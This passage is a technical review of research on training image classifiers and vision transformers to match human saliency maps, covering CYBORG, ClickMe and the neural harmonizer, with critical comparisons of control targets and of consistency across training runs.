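Input gradients or occlusion would be a better test, because the CYBORG loss doesn't train those maps directly. The choice of saliency method can matter a lot. In Re Depaolini and Hasson's results, ResNet152 was much more consistent than DenseNet161 with Grad-CAM (0.99 versus 0.78), but the two were almost equal with LIME, which hides parts of the image (0.86 versus 0.85). If the gain for guided face detectors also appeared with a method like LIME, it would be much stronger evidence that the networks themselves had become more alike.

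S_stability also doesn't measure agreement with people, because the formula contains no human map. The guided networks could have reached 0.92 by matching human attention on each face, but only if the match was very close. If SSIM behaved like a correlation, and the runs had nothing in common except the human map, each run would need to correlate with that map at about 0.96, the square root of 0.92, which would be remarkable on unfamiliar faces. If the actual correlation is lower, the runs must share something else, such as a tendency to highlight the middle of any face. Human drawings for a few hundred of the test faces would be enough to measure it.

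## Replacing the human map with noise, blobs and masks

Boyd and colleagues also trained networks with the CYBORG loss on maps that no person had drawn. If those networks do as well as the human-guided ones, the benefit comes from having a target rather than from human judgement. On faces, a plain blob in the middle of the image gave higher accuracy than the human maps, but on irises and chest X-rays the human maps beat every substitute. These tests measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether a blob would make saliency maps as consistent across runs as human maps do.

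### Noise, inverted maps and a central blob

Three of the substitutes were uniform random noise, human maps with their values reversed so that the regions people ignored became bright, and a Gaussian blob that is brightest at the centre of the image and fades towards the edges. The table shows the mean AUC for each, along with those for ordinary training and for human maps with tuned settings.

| Task | Network | Ordinary | Noise | Inverted | Blob | Human |
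|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | DenseNet-121 | 0.528 | 0.559 | 0.460 | 0.754 | 0.714 |
| Faces | ResNet50 | 0.526 | 0.598 | 0.554 | 0.695 | 0.669 |
| Faces | Inception v3 | 0.555 | 0.675 | 0.662 | 0.738 | 0.704 |
| Irises | DenseNet-121 | 0.881 | 0.889 | 0.823 | 0.848 | 0.929 |
| Irises | ResNet50 | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.921 |
| Irises | Inception v3 | 0.877 | 0.879 | 0.823 | 0.867 | 0.917 |
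| X-rays | DenseNet-121 | 0.734 | 0.699 | 0.444 | 0.726 | 0.762 |
| X-rays | ResNet50 | 0.733 | 0.725 | 0.581 | 0.734 | 0.755 |
| X-rays | Inception v3 | 0.737 | 0.725 | 0.470 | 0.743 | 0.753 |

Replacing human maps with random noise tests whether the extra loss term helps simply by reducing overfitting. The noise is unpredictable on new images, so training on it does not steer the network towards any region. On faces, noise still produced 17% of the accuracy gain from human maps for DenseNet, 50% for ResNet and 81% for Inception. Boyd and colleagues write that noise came nowhere close to human maps, but for Inception on faces its AUC of 0.675 was higher than the 0.628 of human maps with the general setting. Noise helped slightly on irises and lowered accuracy for all three networks on X-rays. The extra loss term alone may therefore account for part of the gain on faces, but not for the gain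 on X-rays.

The inverted maps lowered accuracy in all six comparisons on irises and X-rays, and two of the X-ray networks did worse than guessing. Location clearly matters on those tasks, though the edges of an X-ray would be a poor target regardless of who chose them. In Boyd and colleagues' figures for faces, however, inverted maps improved ResNet slightly and raised Inception from 0.555 to 0.662, which contradicts their statement that inverted maps gave worse results than ordinary training on every task. For Inception, training the map towards the regions people ignored produced 72% of the gain from training it towards the regions they marked.

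The blob beat the human maps on faces with all three architectures. Its leads of 0.026 to 0.040 are 2.5 to 4.6 times their standard errors, so differences between random seeds are unlikely to explain them. Boyd and colleagues attribute the result to having aligned and cropped the faces, which meant that a central blob covered the inner face and closely matched the average human map.

Alignment explains why a blob could work as well as the human maps, but not why it worked better. A target that only resembled the average human map should have lost whatever the individual drawings added. The drawings may have added more noise than information, since many workers were probably guessing. The blob may also have helped because it was compact, and compactness can improve accuracy on these faces without any human map.

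A fixed blob helps only if the useful evidence is in the same central place in each image, and aligning the images doesn't guarantee that. Boyd and colleagues also located the iris in each eye image before cropping it, but the blob lowered accuracy on irises for all three networks. The centre of such an image is probably mostly pupil, while the signs of a spoof, such as the pattern on a contact lens, can lie elsewhere.

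Researchers could test what the individual drawings contribute by giving every face the average human map, or a map drawn for a different face. Both controls keep the general region but remove the connection to the particular image. Boyd and colleagues ran neither, although a study of eye fixations includes a shuffled control.

### Automatic outlines

Boyd and colleagues also replaced the human maps with masks from segmentation networks, which outline parts of an image automatically. Coarse masks covered the face without the hair and neck, the iris without the pupil and eyelids, or the lungs and the area between them. For faces, they added fine masks of the eyes, eyebrows, nose, mouth and ears.

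| Target | DenseNet-121 | ResNet50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, coarse mask | 0.615 | 0.565 | 0.581 |
| Faces, fine mask | 0.670 | 0.639 | 0.675 |
| Irises, coarse mask | 0.900 | 0.897 | 0.894 |
| X-rays, coarse mask | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.744 |

Coarse masks beat ordinary training in all nine comparisons but produced only 17% to 47% of the gain from human maps. Fine masks produced 76% to 81% of it. The fine masks still involve some human judgement, because the team chose the features after seeing that annotators favoured them, but nobody had to mark the individual faces.

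Boyd and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage of human maps to the detail they give for each image. For faces, the blob has no such detail but beat both the masks and the human maps, which undermines that explanation. The explanation is more plausible for irises and X-rays, where human maps led the coarse masks by 0.009 to 0.029. Tuning can't explain that lead, because the masks were tuned over the same settings, and human maps with the general setting still beat the tuned masks. But the human maps might lead only because they cover a better general region. The iris mask, for example, treats the whole visible iris as equally important.

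Another possible substitute is a saliency map from a network already trained with human guidance. In *Teaching AI to Teach*, Crum, Boyd and colleagues train "teacher" networks on a small set of human drawings, then use the teachers' maps as targets for "student" networks on a larger set of images. They also train teachers on labels alone, so comparing the two kinds of teacher could show whether the human content matters. They report that students of the best human-guided teacher did better on images from unfamiliar face generators than networks trained on the small set of human drawings, but their poster gives no numbers.

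### Compact maps without a chosen location

In 2023, Piland and colleagues removed location from the target. They trained DenseNets on the same faces with losses that control only how widely the CAM spreads, measured by its entropy. One loss penalises the squared difference between the average entropy of the network's maps and that of the human maps, so it takes only one number from the human maps. Two others use no human data and push the entropy, or its logarithm, as low as possible. The table shows the mean AUC over ten runs, with one standard deviation.

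| Extra term in the loss | Information from people | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.561 ± 0.05 |
| CYBORG | Full maps | 0.636 ± 0.02 |
| Match human entropy | Average spread of the maps | 0.710 ± 0.02 |
| Minimise log entropy | None | 0.731 ± 0.05 |
| Minimise entropy | None | 0.758 ± 0.03 |
| CYBORG and log entropy | Full maps | 0.775 ± 0.02 |

Matching the spread of the human maps gave higher accuracy than matching the maps themselves, and the two losses that used no human data did better still. The CYBORG networks here scored 0.636 with squared error and equal weights, so training with human maps can do better than that. Even the tuned DenseNets in the 2024 study reached only 0.714, though on a different training schedule.

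The most accurate networks had an entropy of about 2.0 to 2.5, equivalent to an even spread over 7 to 12 of the 49 grid cells, compared with about 20 cells for the human maps. Minimising entropy directly pushed some networks below 2.0, where accuracy was generally lower. Piland and colleagues introduced the logarithm to prevent this. The logarithm makes the push towards compactness a third as strong at an entropy of 3. They prefer this version, although plain minimisation had a higher mean AUC, by only about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference.

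Adding human maps to the log-entropy loss raised the AUC from 0.731 to 0.775, so the maps seem to help. But the combination scores only 0.017 higher than plain entropy minimisation, which could be chance, and it used specially chosen weights. These experiments cover only one architecture and one task, where the blob had already matched or beaten human maps. Compactness might help much less on X-rays, where the evidence appears in different places.

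Piland and colleagues also plotted the entropy of each run's maps and found that it varied less between runs when they added human guidance. But similar entropy doesn't mean that the maps highlight the same place. Two maps that each mark a single but different cell both have an entropy of 0. An entropy loss doesn't specify which region to highlight, so each run could highlight a different one. Accuracy could then rise without the maps becoming more consistent across runs.

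### Three uses of human annotations on deepfakes

A newer deepfake study, *I-SPAI* (Hrvatič, Peer and colleagues, 2026), found little benefit from the CYBORG loss. The study used video frames to make 2,880 pairs of real and fake faces. Each fake blends a real face with an altered copy of itself, which leaves the kinds of flaw that many deepfakes share. In an online survey, 435 participants picked the fake in each pair and named the type of flaw: texture, misplaced features, colour or a visible boundary. They could also mark suspicious areas on a 10 × 10 grid.

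The team then trained one architecture, EfficientNet-B4, to use these annotations in different ways, and tested it on four other deepfake collections.

| Use of the annotations | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.812 |
| Predict the type of flaw | 0.817 |
| Predict the human map alongside the classification | 0.815 |
| Predict the human map first, then classify from those features | 0.822 |
| CYBORG loss | 0.804 |

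Hrvatič and colleagues conclude that marked locations are the most useful kind of human annotation, provided that the network has to predict them explicitly. The evidence for this is weak because they report no repeated training runs. They estimated a standard error of 0.006 for these scores by repeatedly resampling the test data, which measures how much a score might change with different test videos, not with a different random seed. In the CYBORG experiments on faces, AUC had a standard deviation of at least 0.013 between runs. If it varied as much here, the best model's lead of 0.010 could easily come from the seed.

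The comparison with the baseline is also unequal. The baseline started from ImageNet weights, while the other networks in the table had extra training on blended faces before training on human annotations. Without that extra training, the network that predicted the type of flaw scored 0.798, below the baseline. A network with the extra training and no human annotations would be a fairer baseline, but the results don't include one.

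The human maps used in the CYBORG loss were blocky and noisy because most training images had only about two annotations. Hrvatič and colleagues weighted the two loss terms equally. Even the best model didn't learn to find flaws reliably. Its predicted maps highlighted the background of images it classified as real and were inconsistent on those it classified as fake. Any gain may therefore come from the extra layers or task. Replacing the human maps with blobs or random maps would test this, but the team doesn't report using any non-human target.

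### Earlier doubts from question answering

Before CYBORG, some researchers had questioned the value of human maps. In visual question answering, a network answers a question about a photograph, but it can often guess the answer from the question alone because some answers are much more common than others. Two methods, HINT and SCR, try to prevent this by making the answer depend on relevant parts of the picture. HINT penalises the network for ranking the importance of regions differently from people. SCR penalises it when a region marked as unimportant affects the correct answer more than an important one does.

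In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested both methods with human, reversed and random cues. The common answers in their main benchmark differ between the training and test sets. For example, "no" is more frequent than "yes" in training but less frequent in testing. The table shows the mean accuracy over five runs, and the rank correlation between the importance HINT assigns to each region and the importance people assign to it.

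| Cues | HINT accuracy | SCR accuracy | HINT agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% | 0.011 |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 0.102 |
| Reversed | 48.0% | 49.2% | −0.005 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 0.051 |
| Random, changing every epoch | 48.1% | 49.2% | 0.057 |

The content of the cues made no meaningful difference to accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra loss simply weakened what the networks had learned about common answers. HINT's accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with human cues and to 67.2% with reversed ones, while its accuracy on questions with more varied answers hardly improved. On a benchmark where the common answers stayed the same, both methods reduced accuracy. The team also tested a loss that uses no visual cues and pushes the score of every answer towards zero. Applied to only 1% of the training data, it reached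 48.9% accuracy.

This experiment, unlike the CYBORG substitutions, also measured how well the networks' saliency agreed with the human cues. Training on human cues improved agreement for HINT, but the correlation was only 0.102, and random cues produced about half the gain. For SCR, training on reversed cues gave better agreement with the human cues (0.058) than training on the human cues themselves (0.034). HINT's results show that human content can affect a network's saliency without affecting its accuracy, so the accuracy results for blobs and noise can't show how those targets affect the maps.

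Later work found that better cues can help. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combined an alignment loss with training on altered inputs, where the network has to answer correctly when it receives only the important regions and be uncertain when it receives only the unimportant ones. This improved accuracy, by up to 4.7 percentage points on one benchmark with shifted answers, and random cues didn't produce the same improvement.

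In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) argue that earlier tests were unfair because the networks often did not receive the relevant information. These networks work from a list of detected objects, which included every needed object for only 30% of the training questions. When Reich and Schultz added the missing objects and matched the cues to them correctly, the gain from VisFIS on suitable questions with shifted answers rose from 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points.

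Both replies show that the right location can matter, but they provide less evidence about human attention. In the benchmarks with these large gains, questions are generated from a description of each scene, so the relevant objects are known without asking anyone where to look. Reich and Schultz also tested human heatmaps, with five runs per model, and found no consistent benefit. They caution that this dataset had sparser object labels and vaguer questions, which made a proper test difficult.

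### Is saliency a red herring?

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, questioned whether making a network's saliency map look right also makes the network work better on unfamiliar data. They built two X-ray tasks with deliberate shortcuts. In the enlarged-heart task, 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one collection of X-rays, and 90% of those in the test set came from another. The pneumonia task did the same with the direction from which the X-ray was taken.

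They trained ten networks with each of several methods. One method shuffles the pixels outside a mask and trains only on the resulting images. A second, ActDiff, shows the network both the original and the shuffled image and penalises differences between its internal features for the two. A third, GradMask, penalises input gradients outside the mask. The table shows AUC and the overlap between the mask and the pixels with the largest input gradients.

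| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff gave the highest accuracy with slightly less overlap than ordinary training, while GradMask gave the most overlap but predicted no better than guessing. Viviano and colleagues concluded that better saliency was not reliably connected to better generalisation on these X-rays, although it was on simple artificial images.

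The heart task also tests a non-human target, because its mask was the same circle for every X-ray. The team chose the circle to exclude the edges, where the two collections differed. The gains on that task therefore didn't require an expert to mark individual scans, and the overlap score measures agreement with that circle, not with a radiologist. These gains don't contradict the CYBORG blob's poor results on X-rays, because the researchers had put a shortcut in the heart data and had reason to expect it near the edges. When they removed the link between hospital and disease, ordinary training reached 0.93 and GradMask 0.94.

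Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that they used small datasets with extreme differences between training and testing, and that a shortcut can also lie inside the mask. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) point out that gradient penalties apply only at the training images, which could help to explain why they work poorly. For example, an irrelevant feature y might be 0 in one hospital's X-rays and 1 in the other's, and a network's output might include the term 3y² − 2y³. The gradient of this term, 6y − 6y², is zero at both values, so the network gets no penalty even though its output changes by 1 from one hospital to the other.

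Heo and colleagues show that a gradient penalty works across the whole range of inputs only if the network's output changes very smoothly, and that this smoothness can reduce accuracy. They propose training the network to give the right answer even when the irrelevant region is altered. Combining this with a gradient penalty reduced errors by 20% to 90% compared with the best earlier methods. So a saliency map that doesn't highlight the irrelevant region may be poor evidence that the network ignores it.

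### The missing consistency test

The controls differ in what they measured besides accuracy.

| Study | Targets other than human maps | Agreement of maps with people or a mask | Similarity of maps between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd and colleagues | Noise, inverted maps, blob, automatic masks | Not scored | Not scored |
| Piland and colleagues | Entropy | Not scored | Only how widely each run's maps spread |
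| Shrestha and colleagues | Reversed and random cues | Scored | Not scored |
| Viviano and colleagues | Fixed circle | Scored against the mask | Not scored |

No published study seems to have scored consistency across runs for networks trained to match a non-human map. Boyd and colleagues print averaged maps for each run, and *Explain To Me* reports S_stability scores, but both cover only ordinary and human-guided training. These results therefore don't show that human judgement causes the higher scores under human guidance. Training on a blob could plausibly produce scores at least as high, because it gives every run the same simple target for every image.

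The test might need no new training. Boyd and colleagues trained ten networks for each substitute, task and architecture, about 390 in all. If they kept the weights, anyone with access could compute S_stability for the blob, noise and mask networks and compare it with the human-guided scores. They would also need to subtract the similarity between maps of different images, so that networks that had learned only the blob would not score well. Human maps would show a distinct benefit if the networks trained on them scored higher after the subtraction than those trained on blobs or automatic masks.

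## Training ImageNet classifiers on human clicks

The CYBORG studies had no human maps for their test faces, so they couldn't show whether a guided network agrees with people on a particular new image. A team at Brown University could test this because it had collected human maps for nearly 200,000 ImageNet photographs and kept some of them out of training. Human-guided training greatly increased agreement with people on new photographs, by more than any map that highlights the same central area in every image could explain. But the increase appeared in one kind of saliency map and not another, and the team didn't report whether maps from independent runs became more alike.

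### The ClickMe game

ClickMe was based on Clicktionary, a two-player game. One player marked parts of a photograph, and the other saw only those parts and tried to name the object. Pairing players was too slow for collecting a large dataset, so ClickMe replaced the second player with a neural network, VGG16.

In each round of the game in *Learning what and where to attend*, the player sees a photograph with the object's name above it and moves the cursor over the most useful parts. The cursor leaves a trail of squares 14 pixels wide, and the network receives only the marked places, enlarged to 21-pixel squares. The round ends when the right answer is among the network's top five guesses, or after seven seconds. Faster rounds earn more points, and the top scorers won gift cards.

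In 2017, a total of 1,235 players made 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs, about 2.4 per photograph. They mostly marked animals' faces and vehicle parts such as wheels and cockpits.

The team found no sign that players, in trying to win, learned to mark what VGG16 responds to instead of what people find useful. The 200 most active players succeeded in 53.64% of the first half of their rounds and 53.61% of the second half, so they didn't get better at helping the network.

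Two players' maps of the same photograph had an average rank correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.18 for maps of different photographs. Centre bias and other general habits therefore account for some of the similarity between players, but most of it depends on the photograph.

The team also checked that the marked parts help people recognise objects. It gave 120 people about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden photograph contained an animal. Some saw the parts marked in ClickMe and reached their best accuracy when only 6% of the pixels were visible. Others saw the parts that attract attention when people look at a picture without a task, and reached their best accuracy only when the whole picture was visible.

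### Training an attention module on clicks

The team used the maps to train a ResNet-50 with an added attention module called GALA. The module multiplies the values in a layer's feature maps by weights between −1 and 1, which it computes from the image. Each weight combines a global part, which depends on the features present anywhere in the image, with a local part, which depends on the location. The network has six of these modules, each working on a 14 × 14 grid. The program condenses each module's weights into a single attention map and compares it with the click map:

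loss = label loss + λ × sum over modules of ‖scaled attention map − scaled click map‖

The double bars mean the ordinary distance between two maps, and scaling gives both maps the same overall length. The next table gives results on held-out photographs for networks trained from scratch on the ClickMe images. Top-1 error is the share of photographs for which the network's top prediction is wrong. Agreement is the rank correlation between the network's maps and human maps, divided by the correlation between two players (0.58).

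| Network | Human supervision | Top-1 error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 63.68% | 43.61% |
| ResNet-50 | Click maps | 61.32% | 31.18% |
| ResNet-50 with GALA | None | 53.90% | 64.21% |
| ResNet-50 with GALA | Boxes around the clicks | 58.14% | 76.42% |
| ResNet-50 with GALA | Click maps | 49.29% | 88.56% |

For the network with GALA, click maps improved both accuracy and agreement. Replacing the click maps with boxes that just enclosed the marked area tested whether the detail in the clicks mattered. The boxes produced half the gain in agreement but made the network less accurate than it was with no human supervision. Evidently, a rough location can make an attention map look more human without helping the network classify the image. The table doesn't report the spread across runs, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

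Without GALA, training on clicks lowered agreement from 44% to 31%. A click map of a different photograph would score about the same (0.18 / 0.58 = 31%). In that network, the loss compared the click maps directly with the feature maps used for classification. Training on human clicks therefore doesn't guarantee a saliency map closer to human attention, and the part of the network that the clicks act on also matters.

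The gain also appeared on full ImageNet, although only about 15% of the training photographs had click maps. Top-1 error for the network with GALA fell from 27.28% to 26.17% with click maps, but only to 27.24% with boxes.

To choose λ, the team trained five networks at each of several values. They reported a trade-off between matching people and classifying accurately, but chose λ = 6, which improved both. Agreement rose from 63% without click maps to 88%.

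These agreement scores are for the attention maps, which the loss trains directly. For gradient maps, the study provides only examples. In these, the click-trained network puts more weight on details such as animal faces and headlights.

### More accurate networks agree less with people

Fel and colleagues compared the input gradients of 84 existing networks with the click maps. The closest match, DenseNet121, had a correlation of about 0.25, only 38% of the human ceiling of 0.66. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement tended to fall as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, reached 22% of the human ceiling, the same as a network with 63% accuracy.

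Fel and colleagues suggest that the most accurate networks may have surpassed people, or may exploit shortcuts in ImageNet, such as backgrounds that tend to appear with certain objects. A third possibility is that input gradients are a worse guide to newer architectures. Fine-grained noise in the gradients doesn't fully explain the pattern, which remained when the team shrank the maps by factors of 4 and 16.

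### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues then developed the neural harmonizer, a loss that trains a network's input gradients to match the click maps. For each photograph with a click map, it works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to every pixel.
2. Turn this map and the click map into Gaussian pyramids, by repeatedly blurring and shrinking them. Clicks aren't accurate to the pixel, and the coarser levels reward the network for highlighting the right region even if the exact outline is wrong.
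3. Standardise each map at each level by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Gradients and click frequencies have different scales, and this step makes them comparable.
4. Set all negative values to zero, so that only areas of above-average importance count.
5. Measure the distance between the two maps at each level and add up the distances.

The full loss is:

loss = label loss + λ₁ × (sum of the distances) + λ₂ × (sum of the squared network weights)

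The last term discourages large weights. In the following example, people marked only the first of four cells.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human map | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human map after steps 3 and 4 | 1.73 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network's map | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Network's map, standardised | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Network's map after steps 3 and 4 | 1.34 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

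The distance at this level is √(0.39² + 0.45²), or about 0.59. Multiplying the network's map by 100 or swapping cells 3 and 4 wouldn't change the distance. The loss therefore controls where the strongest gradients are, but not how strong they are or how the network ranks the less important areas.

The harmonizer needs more computation than CYBORG because each training step must compute how the gradients would change if the weights changed. Fel and colleagues still trained on all of ImageNet, in about a day per network on specialised chips. They left out the map term for photographs without click maps.

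Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, gives a theoretical argument for training on explanations. He proves that if two networks have the same gradients for every possible input, their outputs can differ only by a constant, as 3x and 3x + 2 do. He proves the same for integrated gradients and occlusion. In principle, then, a network that learns another system's explanations also learns its decisions.

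The harmonizer is far from meeting the theorem's conditions. It compares maps only on training photographs, and it discards much of the maps' information. Because the maps are standardised, a network and a copy with all its outputs multiplied by ten would have the same map loss, although their outputs differ by more than a constant. Click maps also record what players consider useful, which isn't the gradient of any human decision.

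### Agreement after harmonization

Fel and colleagues harmonized four networks: VGG16, ResNet50, EfficientNetB0 and a vision transformer (ViT). Agreement with people on held-out photographs rose for all four. The ViT went from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy improved by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 improved by similar amounts. EfficientNetB0's agreement also rose a lot, but its accuracy hardly changed. The team gives exact figures only for the ViT and shows the other networks on a chart.

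The harmonized ViT's maps must follow the content of individual photographs rather than repeat one central blob. They score 72.6%. The average click map, which ignores the photograph, must score below 38%, because 42 of the 84 ordinary networks beat it and the best of them scored 38%. This result is much stronger evidence of agreement with people than the averaged pictures in the CYBORG studies.

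The accuracy gain is less certain. The team trained ResNet50 and VGG16 with its own settings but without click maps, and confirmed that both networks matched their published accuracy. It doesn't report this check for the ViT, so some of that network's 4% gain could come from the training settings. The team also didn't train with object outlines or any other non-human target, so it is unclear how much of the gain in agreement requires human clicks. Automatic outlines might produce much of it, since boxes produced half of the gain in the earlier study.

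Harmonization did not improve the ViT's match with human clicks when Fel, Felipe and colleagues used a different saliency method, attention rollout, in *Aligning human and machine vision*, the supplement to the study. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all the layers to estimate how much each image patch contributes to the ViT's final layer. The resulting maps had a correlation with the click maps of 0.393 for the ordinary ViT and 0.38 for the harmonized one. The team concludes that harmonization changes how the ViT uses visual information in its decisions, not where it directs its attention.

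The rollout result also makes ordinary networks' poor agreement with people look less serious. The 0.393 figure appears to be a raw correlation. If so, dividing it by 0.66 gives about 60%, and an ordinary ViT agrees with people far better by rollout than any of the 84 networks did by input gradients. The choice of saliency method may therefore explain part of the apparent drift away from people.

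### Tests on other human data

The harmonized networks also matched the Clicktionary maps better, which were not used in the loss. Those maps are more reliable than the ClickMe maps but far fewer, covering 200 photographs of animals and vehicles. This is a fairly easy test because the same laboratory collected both sets with similar instructions. The paper is also slightly inconsistent, because its chart of these results includes MobileNetV1 instead of the ViT, but its description of the training doesn't mention MobileNetV1.

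A harder test measured decisions instead of saliency maps. Fel and colleagues showed 199 people greyscale versions of the Clicktionary photographs, with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible against a scrambled background. Participants had 550 milliseconds to view each picture and press a key for "animal" or "not an animal". The networks classified the same pictures, and the team compared how quickly people's and networks' accuracy rose as more of the object became visible.

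Among ordinary networks, BagNet33 matched people most closely, but its ImageNet accuracy was only 63%. The harmonized networks, especially the ViT, matched people well and were also accurate. The ordinary ViT needed more of the important pixels than people did. The loss didn't require the harmonized networks to match people in this way, so the result is good evidence that harmonization changed the ViT's decisions as well as its gradients. It shows that the harmonized ViT can make better use of the parts people marked, but not whether it ignores everything else, because the rest of the photograph was hidden.

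Agreement between maps only roughly predicted agreement between decisions. Across the ordinary networks, scores on the ClickMe maps correlated at 0.51 with scores on the rapid-recognition test. For the Clicktionary maps, the correlation was only 0.21 and not statistically significant, even though the test used the same photographs and revealed pixels according to those maps.

### Consistency between runs

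Fel and colleagues don't report training any harmonized network more than once. Their error bars come from resampling the data, so they don't show how much agreement would change with a new random seed. The earlier study trained five networks at each value of λ, but it doesn't compare their maps with one another.

The agreement scores still give a rough estimate of how much consistency the shared human target would produce. The earlier formula for two runs also holds for rank correlations. The harmonized ViT's score of 72.6% corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.48. If two harmonized runs had only the human map in common, their gradient maps would correlate at about 0.48², or 0.23. The same calculation gives 0.04 for the ordinary ViT. Real runs probably have other things in common, so both figures could be much higher. But even the large increase in agreement with humans doesn't guarantee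 that a retrained network would give a similar map.

Measuring consistency directly would require training several harmonized networks with different seeds. Other researchers could do this with the code Fel and colleagues have released, and each network would take about a day of computing.

### Newer networks

More recent networks still tend to agree less with people as they become more accurate. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) compared hundreds of networks, about 30% of which were as accurate as people on ImageNet. Agreement with the click maps peaked at about 50%, for an adversarially trained ResNet50, and dropped sharply among more accurate networks. Linsley and colleagues used smoothed gradients, so this peak isn't directly comparable with the 38% that Fel and colleagues found.

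Differences in training data and methods helped explain which of the less accurate networks agreed best with people, but not which of the more accurate ones did. Linsley and colleagues think the most accurate networks have learned to use features that people don't, such as background textures and printed labels.

They also argue that harmonization still works and makes networks better at predicting the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. But they cite experiments from 2022 and 2023 and don't report harmonizing any of the newest networks. Fel and colleagues had left out CLIP because it was too expensive to train, and warned that a network of that size might need more click maps. So it is still unknown whether harmonization helps the largest vision models.

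Several other kinds of training increase agreement without any human maps. Fel reports higher agreement in 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks both to classify images and to model which images are likely to occur. They varied the balance between the two goals from 0 (classification only) to 1 (image modelling only) and kept the architecture and data the same. Agreement with the click maps was highest at 0.3. They trained only 11 networks across this range, so the exact position of the peak could depend on the random seed, but the result suggests that the training objective alone can affect agreement.

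Adversarial training is the most relevant alternative because it may improve both agreement with people and consistency across runs. An adversarially trained network agreed best with people in the 2025 comparison, and Gong, Dou and Farnia found that adversarial training made saliency maps more similar across random seeds. Neither result required people to mark images. The harmonized ViT's score of 72.6% is still well above the adversarially trained network's 50%, though the two studies computed their gradient maps differently.

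## Training a vision transformer on eye fixations

The neural harmonizer changed a vision transformer's gradients but not how closely its attention map matched human clicks. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Ethan Knights trained the attention map directly on maps of where people look in photographs. The network's map moved closer to the human map on every test image. It also matched people better than the map of a control network, which Knights trained on the same human maps paired with the wrong photographs. But Knights reports only one network of each kind, and the training rewarded changes to the network's map that kept its decisions the same.

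### How attention becomes a map

Knights used ViT-B/16, which divides an image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and has 12 layers. In each layer, every token collects information from all the others through 12 attention heads. Each head compares a "query" from the receiving token with a "key" from each sending token and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. Each sending token then passes on its "value", a third list of numbers, multiplied by its weight.

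The weights in a late layer are hard to interpret because each patch token already contains information from other patches. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), tries to trace the information back to where it started. It averages the weights over the heads and mixes them equally with the identity matrix I, because each token also keeps a copy of itself. It then multiplies the layers together:

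R(layer L) = ½ × (A(layer L) + I) × R(layer L − 1)

Here A holds the averaged weights, and the class token's row of the final R is the saliency map. As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains, this is equivalent to multiplying the weights along each path from a patch to the class token and adding up the products. The next table shows a toy transformer with two patches and two layers.

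| Receiving token | From class token | From patch 1 | From patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, class token | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1, patch 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Layer 1, patch 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Layer 2, class token | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Rollout, class token | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

In layer 2, the class token gives patch 2 four times as much weight as patch 1. Rollout still ranks patch 1 higher, because patch 2 already contained a lot of information from patch 1.

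### The fixation data and the loss

The human maps come from SALICON, which covers 10,000 training and 5,000 validation photographs. SALICON recorded attention with a computer mouse instead of an eye tracker, so its "fixations" are approximate. Knights blurred them into heatmaps and trained the network with this loss:

total loss = (change in the final class token) + λ × KL(attention map, human map)

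The first term is the mean squared difference between the class tokens of the network being trained and a frozen copy of the original. It replaces the usual label loss, so training used no class labels. Knights set λ to 1 without trying other values. Training updated only the attention modules, which hold 32.7% of the network's 86 million parameters, and left the rest, including the classification head, fixed.

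### Human maps on the wrong photographs

As a control, Knights repeated the training with the human maps shuffled, so that each photograph was paired with another photograph's map. Suppose that people look at cell 1 in half of the photographs and at cell 2 in the other half. With matched maps, a network can learn which cell people look at in each photograph and bring its KL down to 0. If the maps are shuffled, it can't predict the target from the photograph, so it does best by putting half its weight on each cell every time, for a KL of about 0.69. A network trained on shuffled maps can therefore learn the average human map, including its centre bias, but not where people look in a particular photograph.

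The tuned network agreed with people better than both the original and the shuffled network on Pearson correlation, NSS, AUC-Judd, KL and SIM (p < 0.001 for every comparison). Knights shows the scores only in a chart. The p-values don't show how large the gains were, because with 5,000 photographs even a small difference can be highly significant.

The control shows that matching each map to its photograph matters, which no CYBORG substitute tested, but it doesn't show that the maps had to come from people. Outlines of the main objects would also differ between photographs and might work as well. SALICON's photographs already have such outlines, which Knights used in the analysis but not as a training target. The two networks may also have trained for different lengths of time, because training stopped once the validation loss levelled off.

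### Which images gained most

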